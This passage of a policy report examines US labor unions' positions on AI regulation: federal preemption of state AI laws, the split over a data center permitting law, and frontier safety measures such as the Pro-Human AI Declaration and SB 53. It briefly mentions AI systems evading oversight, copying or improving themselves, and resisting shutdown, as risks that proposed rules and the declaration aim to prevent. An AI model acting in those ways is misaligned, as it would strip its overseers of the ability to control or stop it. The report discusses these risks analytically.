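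The frontier rules targeted developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), catastrophic risk meant a foreseeable risk of death or injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage. The plan would have to cover a developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Twice a year, auditors licensed by a federal center would assess whether the developer was complying and whether its safeguards were adequate. Auditors who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report violations to federal or state attorneys general. Penalties could reach $1 million a day. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) adds that employees and contractors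 who reported violations of federal AI law would be protected from retaliation.

In exchange, the draft would bar states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models for three years, or longer if Congress extended the ban. It defines development as what a developer does, or directs others to do, before deployment. States could still enforce laws on the use of AI and laws of general applicability.

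| State law | Under the draft |
|---|---|
| California's AB 2013, on summaries of training data | Preempted |
| California's SB 942, on AI transparency | Preempted in part, including watermarking |
| Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Replaced by the federal rules, with a role for state attorneys general |
| Laws on companion chatbots | Kept |
| Labor, civil rights and consumer privacy laws | Kept |
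| Laws on employers' use of AI | Kept, on a plain reading |

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) confirms that labor protections would stay with the states. A law like SB 947, which regulates how AI is used, would almost certainly have survived. The draft even included a few measures unions had sought, such as better federal data on AI and jobs and more disclosure when AI is a substantial factor in a mass layoff.

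The AFL-CIO opposed the draft Great American AI Act. In the AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, the presidents of the AFT and of the Association of Flight Attendants-CWA said they were echoing the federation's statement. They gave the draft a "hard no," calling it a giveaway to the AI industry that would block responsible state laws and give a handful of billionaires free rein. The federation itself had already argued that federal law should set a floor for state regulation, and it had told Congress only weeks before that it would not accept a ceiling. The draft would have set a ceiling on the regulation of AI development.

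The bill would send auditors into the largest AI companies twice a year, so "free rein" is an odd description of it. The two presidents did not mention the audits, which they apparently considered minor compared with preemption.

Two weeks later, AFSCME, the AFT, CWA and the Service Employees made a more careful case by joining many consumer, civil rights and children's groups in signing Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). The AFL-CIO did not sign. The coalition argued that development and use cannot be separated, because the main way to stop a model from doing something dangerous is to train it not to. If a state forbids AI that helps users build a biological weapon, a company has to comply during development, so it could claim that the law regulates development. The coalition expected companies to make this claim against nearly any AI law, and attorneys general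 with small budgets to give up before a court ruled.

The draft could be read more narrowly, since a law about what a deployed system may do does not "specifically" regulate development just because the developer has to prepare for it. But courts would have to decide what "specifically" means, and the coalition was right that the cost of litigation favors the companies. Laws on automated vehicles are a plausible target. Arkansas, for example, requires that a self-driving system be able to cross railroad tracks safely before the car may operate. That rule concerns how the system is built, and it matters to transportation unions.

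Two demands in the federation's principles, creative workers' consent before companies train models on their work and testing before deployment, concern AI development. For three years, the ban would also have stopped states from passing laws specifically to require either. Without the training data summaries that AB 2013 requires, writers and actors would have a harder time discovering that a company used their work, although the law doesn't let them veto training.

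Labor and the groups most concerned about catastrophic risk both opposed the preemption. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed the preemption. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake." His group then released a letter from more than 200 state lawmakers in 42 states opposing any preemption of state AI laws, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). The House Democratic commission had rejected the draft within hours.

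### The case for one national rule

Obernolte and Trahan had better arguments than their critics acknowledged. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), they presented the choice as one between a clear national framework and laws that cannot keep up. A frontier model is a single product, built in one state and used in all 50. Its developer cannot easily train a separate version for each state, so the strictest large state ends up setting the rules for everyone, including people who had no vote there. People in states that do nothing depend on another state's choices, and Obernolte and Trahan argued that protections that vary by zip code "are not enough." The AFL-CIO partly agrees, since it wants a federal baseline for the same reason.

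Complying with state AI laws also costs companies money. By the Progressive Caucus's count, 38 states adopted or enacted around 100 AI measures in 2025 alone. The caucus offered the figure as proof that states were doing their job, but more laws also mean more legal work for companies that operate in several states. Large developers can pay for that work, while a start-up that sells hiring software may have to stay out of some states. State laws can also conflict. One state might require an employer to keep applicants' data to check for discrimination, and another might require it to delete the same data to protect their privacy.

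National security is another reason to regulate AI federally rather than state by state. Federal agencies have classified information about weapons and foreign AI programs that state legislatures can't see, so they are better placed to judge whether a model is dangerous. In China, one national government sets policy for developers. If American companies lose time complying with dozens of overlapping regimes and fall behind, California and the AFL-CIO will have little say over how the leading systems work.

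Labor usually answers the competition argument as Shuler does, by calling the choice between competitiveness and workers' rights a false one. This is convincing for workplace laws, since limiting cameras in warehouse bathrooms does not slow the training of a model. It is less convincing for rules on AI development, where testing and audits take time. The Gallup question that Shuler cited also weakens her claim, because it asked people whether they wanted safety rules even if they slowed progress. Most did, which is a good reason to accept the tradeoff but not to deny that it exists.

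Opponents of preemption have the stronger argument on whether state laws conflict. The Demand Progress coalition maintained that few states have passed real regulation and that their legislators deliberately kept the laws in harmony. DLA Piper's analysis gives this some support. It found that the draft's frontier provisions borrowed heavily from the California and New York laws and resembled the Illinois one. Laws that Congress can combine so easily are unlikely to conflict seriously. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, Congress would also have had less state law to draw on.

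The case for preempting state laws on employers' use of AI is weak, because companies that operate in several states already deal with different minimum wages and leave laws. The case is strong for laws on the development of frontier models, provided that the federal rules are at least as good as the ones they replace and last as long as the ban does. The draft nearly met the requirement on duration, because its disclosure and audit rules would expire after three years, along with the preemption. But Congress could have renewed the preemption and let the audits lapse. The federal minimum that labor wants would prevent that, but companies would still face different state laws above the minimum.

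### Data centers divide the unions

The unions that had jointly opposed the moratorium split over the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), a major law for the AI industry that Congress passed in late 2026. BAAJA is a permitting and energy law and does not ban state AI laws. According to *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026), it cuts red tape for power and infrastructure projects, which will help the data center boom. The law sets deadlines for federal reviews and limits lawsuits against projects. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, the House passed it on December 1, and Trump had signed it by December 3.

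Construction unions supported the permitting bill and applauded its passage, though most Democrats voted against it, according to McIntosh (2026), in *Lame duck Congress passes permitting reform*. The Boilermakers, who had signed the 2025 letter against the moratorium, celebrated the prospect of more work for skilled trades. In early October, one important construction union, apparently the Electrical Workers, had still not endorsed the bill, according to Heatmap News' *The Crucial Hardhat Union That Has Yet to Endorse the Permitting Bill* (2026).

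Other signers of the 2025 letter opposed BAAJA. *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA* (Johnson, 2026), written for a climate site that campaigned against the bill, lists the flight attendants and the nurses among the opponents, along with several public employees' unions that objected because the bill threatened federal jobs. Sara Nelson, the flight attendants' president, pointed out that the AI lobby was among the bill's biggest supporters.

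The national AFL-CIO does not appear to have issued its own statement. The clearest hint of its position is in the International Brotherhood of Boilermakers' *Permitting Reform Vote Is TODAY* (2026), an appeal to members on the day of the House vote. It names the federation alongside the building trades, which is second-hand evidence that suggests support. Divisions among the federation's affiliates may explain its silence. At the June convention, Lynch and other union leaders had already rejected a moratorium on building data centers, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez support. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reported that the building trades feared for their members' jobs.

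The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) claims that BAAJA also limits states' powers, by preempting the few means that local, state and tribal authorities have to hold technology companies accountable. These powers cover sites and infrastructure, not AI systems, so a union could consistently defend state AI laws and support BAAJA. But when the issue is construction, unions have agreed much less on labor's argument that states are the last line of defense.

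Congress is already revising the law. On December 3 the Senate approved a follow-up bill, S. 5848, by unanimous consent. It would exempt some data centers that mainly provide internet or communications services from paying for power grid upgrades. *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Earthjustice, an environmental law group, thinks the exemption could extend to cloud computing and to AI services such as ChatGPT. The House is likely to vote on December 8, and the bill will need a two-thirds majority.

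## Frontier safety: what the federation, its institute and its member unions have backed

In March 2026, the AFL-CIO's Technology Institute endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, until it is safe. This endorsement is the best evidence that national labor has taken up frontier safety. The AFL-CIO's role in the fights over preemption is weaker evidence, because the federation could defend frontier safety laws from preemption without having an opinion of them.

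### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The declaration came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce existential risks from powerful technologies. A coalition wrote the 33 principles at a series of workshops and ratified them in New Orleans, according to the launch release, Hardin (2026), *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*. The endorsers include evangelical leaders, progressive Democrats, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. The labor signatories were the Technology Institute, the AFT and SAG-AFTRA.

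The clause on superintelligence would prohibit its development until there is both strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably. The declaration does not specify who would decide when these conditions are met. Another clause requires powerful systems to have an off-switch that lets human operators shut them down promptly. A clause on "reckless architectures" rules out designs that let a system copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. These last two clauses work together, because an off-switch is little use against a system that can copy itself to other computers.

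The ban on self-improvement would probably matter soonest. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (September 2026) noted in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* that, by Anthropic's own account, AI now "leads" more than a quarter of the company's research and development. Whether such work violates the principle depends on the meaning of "autonomously." Anthropic could answer that people still supervise the work, but a strict reader would ask how much supervision is left when AI leads the project.

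The declaration also calls for independent review before companies develop highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control, and for criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. These demands go far beyond the AFL-CIO's Workers First principles, which Ed Wytkind of the Technology Institute described as "a positive vision for new AI-enabled technologies" when they were published. Less than five months later, the institute endorsed a ban on the most powerful AI.

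The federation itself did not sign. Both the federation and its think tank, the Technology Institute, signed the spring 2026 letter asking for a federal floor, where the Economic Policy Institute lists them separately. The Future of Life Institute also signed that letter, so the federation was willing to appear next to it on preemption but has not done so on superintelligence. Perhaps the organizers asked only the Technology Institute, but a think tank so dependent on the federation is unlikely to have signed over Shuler's objections. Most likely, the national office let its think tank sign but did not want to commit 65 unions, some of whose members build data centers.

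The wording is also loose. In the text published by the Future of Life Institute, signatories agree with "the spirit" of the principles, so the Technology Institute could oppose a particular bill against superintelligence without strictly contradicting itself. Stricter terms would probably have kept evangelicals and progressive Democrats from signing the same document. But signers could express doubts. The Project Liberty Institute, for example, attached a note saying that some liability provisions would need elaboration, while the labor bodies attached no such note.

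Neither Shuler nor McFerran appears to have publicly explained the endorsement, so it is hard to know which of the 33 principles attracted the Technology Institute. The launch release quotes the head of the Future of Life Institute and a conservative scholar of family policy, but nobody from labor. McFerran became director only in February, after the New Orleans meeting, and may have inherited the decision. Several of the principles are ordinary labor demands, such as sharing the gains from AI broadly and requiring democratic support for decisions about how AI transforms work. SAG-AFTRA had its own reasons, since actors benefit from labels on AI-generated content. Its general counsel, Jeffrey Bennett, and several members of its Los Angeles board also endorsed the declaration individually.

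### Three state bills

Endorsing a declaration is easy, so support for actual bills would be better evidence. The California and New York legislatures have passed three frontier safety bills between them.

SB 1047, Scott Wiener's 2024 California bill, covered companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model. They would have had to adopt basic safety protocols and keep the ability to shut down a potentially harmful system, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Letter to the Editors of the Financial Times*. Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

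Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and relies more on disclosure. The largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state. They may not retaliate against employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. New York's RAISE Act became law that December, after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53. It requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

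SAG-AFTRA wrote to Newsom in September 2024 urging him to sign SB 1047. We found no position on any of the three bills from the national AFL-CIO or its state federations in California and New York. Unions often register their views with a legislative committee without publicizing them, so one of these bodies may have backed a bill quietly. Still, Gonzalez, who warned that unregulated AI threatens humanity, campaigned publicly for laws like SB 947, and we found no sign that she did anything comparable for SB 53.

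SB 53 would have been an easy bill for labor to support. It does not ban building anything, and its whistleblower protection is effectively a labor law. The AFL-CIO called for similar protections in its own principles about two weeks after Newsom signed the bill.

### The teachers' union

The AFT has gone further on frontier safety than any other affiliate, and did so in little more than a year. In July 2025, it and its New York City local announced the National Academy for AI Instruction, a training center for teachers, with about $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The next month, AFT president Randi Weingarten predicted that AI rules would come "state by state" because there would be no federal ones. Her main worries at the time were chatbot security, privacy, deepfakes and students who stop thinking critically, according to Route Fifty's *Teachers union looks to states and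 industry for AI regulation* (2025).

Sparks (2026) reported in Education Week that by May 2026 the AFT had gone from wanting a "seat at the table" with technology companies to seeking limits on much student use of AI. But Weingarten wrote in *The Race Around AI* that she was not calling for a ban and that AI "is here to stay." Delegates to the union's 2026 convention passed a resolution on protecting democracy, workers, students and the planet in the age of AI (AFT, *Resolutions adopted at Convention 2026*, 2026).

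Weingarten began to talk about extinction in September. On September 15 she spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, apparently the Future of Life Institute conference described in AFP's *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare US left-right alignment* (2026). Five days later she published a column, AFT's *AI safety must be the priority* (2026). She wrote that warnings that rogue AI agents could dominate or even extinguish humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction" (quoted in VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*). She urged officials to make safety as important as innovation, which is a modest remedy if she is right about the danger.

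On December 1, Weingarten (2026) asked for much more in *We Must Keep Humans in Control*. She called for an immediate pause on developing and deploying any frontier system that could cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's survival. The pause would last until developers had adopted safeguards that were binding, effective and checked by outsiders. She also wanted to prohibit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems independently improve their own capabilities, possibly faster than people can oversee.

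The pause would reach further than the declaration's ban on superintelligence, because it could apply to systems that companies are building and selling now. But Weingarten offers no test for which systems are dangerous enough to pause, and companies would surely claim that theirs are not. The Great American AI Act, which she had rejected in June because of its preemption clause, at least quantified catastrophic risk and provided for auditors. She also called for the pause in her own name as president, which does not commit the AFL-CIO or its other affiliates.

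The training academy makes Weingarten's position awkward, since OpenAI and Anthropic build the kind of systems she wants to pause. She answers that the union can work with companies that accept binding safeguards. Her example is a safety and privacy standard for schools, which the AFT (2026), its New York City local and Microsoft announced on September 8 after months of negotiation. It requires AI companies that want their products in classrooms to make independently certified commitments on student data, safety and accountability. She thinks the public should be able to demand similar commitments from frontier developers.

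Critics on the left have objected to the AFT's work with AI companies. World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) objects that the union negotiated the standard with a company that funds its academy. In MORE Caucus' *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten* (2025), two New York City chapter leaders made the milder complaint that rank-and-file members had little say in how the academy was launched. The companies' funding has not silenced the union, since Weingarten has now asked them to halt their most important work. A fairer complaint is that the AFT has used its leverage only for schools. It could make the partnership depend on how OpenAI and Anthropic develop their frontier models, but there is no sign that it has tried.

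### Data centers and the pace of AI

A long pause on frontier development would also reduce the need for new data centers, which construction workers have come to depend on for jobs. Private nonresidential construction spending, excluding data centers, fell by nearly 8% in the year to June 2026, according to *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). Data center spending reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all of that month's growth in nonresidential construction. In Northern Virginia, the boom brought Local 26 of the Electrical Workers longer working hours and hundreds of new apprentices. Hourly pay in the building trades can be high, but steady work is hard to find, so members would be giving up a lot to prevent a danger that may seem remote.

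North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 construction unions, also has ties to OpenAI. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with the company to train construction workers, and in April a labor agreement for the Stargate campus in Michigan, a data center project of Oracle and OpenAI. The unions now have a direct stake in OpenAI's growth, though nothing public suggests that either deal limits what they may say about AI safety.

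When labor leaders rejected a data center moratorium at the June convention, Lynch told Axios that the country could build data centers responsibly and that hospitals and universities would need them. Over the summer, Weingarten said the AFT did not support a national moratorium either, although she had appeared at the event where Sanders unveiled a bill for one.

Weingarten wants to pause frontier development but does not want to stop data center construction. These positions are compatible because data centers also run banking, streaming and hospital software, which a pause on dangerous models would not affect. A data center moratorium would be easy to enforce because nobody can hide a building that size, whereas Weingarten's pause would need inspectors who can tell a dangerous training run from a harmless one.

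The disagreement became public in August, when Don Slaiman, Local 26's political coordinator, argued in The New York Times that people who want to keep using Instagram, online banking and chatbots should support data centers. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in The Guardian that labor must unite against data centers because of the technology they make possible. Turner's members do the kind of office work that AI companies hope to automate, while Slaiman's are paid to build the data centers. The federation includes both unions, so it cannot easily take a side.

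Many workers also have retirement savings in a stock market that AI companies have pushed up, and Mills Rodrigo counts this as another reason for labor to want the industry to succeed. Weingarten draws the opposite conclusion, and on September 15 her union, the AFT, asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to investigate the financial risks of the industry's "debt-laden expansion," partly to protect its members' pensions.

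Shuler has criticized the AI race without asking anyone to slow it down. Speaking alongside Sanders, she called a race to advance AI "at all costs," without guardrails or protections for people, "reckless and dangerous" (Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*). Sanders was using the event to build support for a data center moratorium, but Shuler's criticism is equally compatible with a fast race that has guardrails. By mid-September, according to Hashim and colleagues, the leaders of all the major AI companies had called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. We found no similar call from the national AFL-CIO for slower development.

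The building trades' interests explain why the federation won't support a pause or a data center moratorium, but not its apparent silence on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which don't eliminate construction jobs. Most likely, nobody at the national office thought of those bills as a labor issue.

### Should unions spend influence on frontier safety?

Unions have a reason to worry about superintelligence that most other groups do not, because strikes work only when employers need the strikers. If AI could do nearly all work, unions would have almost nothing to withhold, and contract terms on notice or retraining would soon be worth little. The declaration describes a related danger, a "race to replace" people in most jobs and decision-making roles. If this is right, limits on the most capable systems would protect the bargaining power that labor's other demands depend on.

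Union leaders have good reason to be careful about how they discuss the end of work. A skeptic could point out that AI executives have predicted it for years. Mills Rodrigo lists forecasts by Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, and notes that employers already use AI to justify cutting labor costs, whether or not it can replace the workers. A union that repeats such forecasts may frighten its own members into concessions. But this is a weak reason to stay out of legislation, because incident reports and whistleblower protections are useful even if superintelligence is decades away.

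The harder objection is that unions have limited influence. California's unions already had to make concessions to get SB 947. If they had also pressed Newsom on frontier safety, they might have won even less for nurses and warehouse workers, who have few other lobbyists. Well-funded groups already campaign on catastrophic risk. Hardin reports that the Future of Life Institute planned to spend up to $8 million on one advertising campaign.

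But advertising is a poor substitute for members who vote in nearly every legislative district, and some kinds of support take little work. A letter backing SB 53 would have taken a few hours of staff time, while a campaign for a national pause could occupy the federation for years and turn the building trades against it. The objection is therefore a convincing reason not to campaign for a pause, but a much weaker reason not to send a letter.

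A teachers' union can demand independent tests of an AI model without knowing how to run them, just as it can demand safe school buildings without employing engineers, so lack of expertise is a smaller problem than it looks. But the union does need someone who can read a bill closely, as the AFT's "free rein" complaint about the Great American AI Act suggests. The Technology Institute could do this for the affiliates.

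Union leaders who raise catastrophic AI risk have some support in public opinion. In a September 2026 poll cited by Hashim and colleagues, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity." Of the 1,004 likely voters surveyed for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. The declaration's organizers had an interest in that result, and respondents who fear extinction may still vote based on wages. Even so, the polls suggest that the concern is common enough to discuss at a union meeting.

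Unions would also have to accept unusual allies. The World Socialist Web Site attacked Weingarten for sharing a platform with Bannon, and some of her members presumably disliked it too. But labor needed Republican votes to defeat the ten-year moratorium, and it will need them again to pass workplace laws in conservative states.

The federation could support disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection without eliminating any electricians' jobs. To keep the building trades' support, it would have to assure them that it would go no further. They have had more reason to doubt such an assurance since December 1, when the president of one of the federation's largest affiliates called for a pause.
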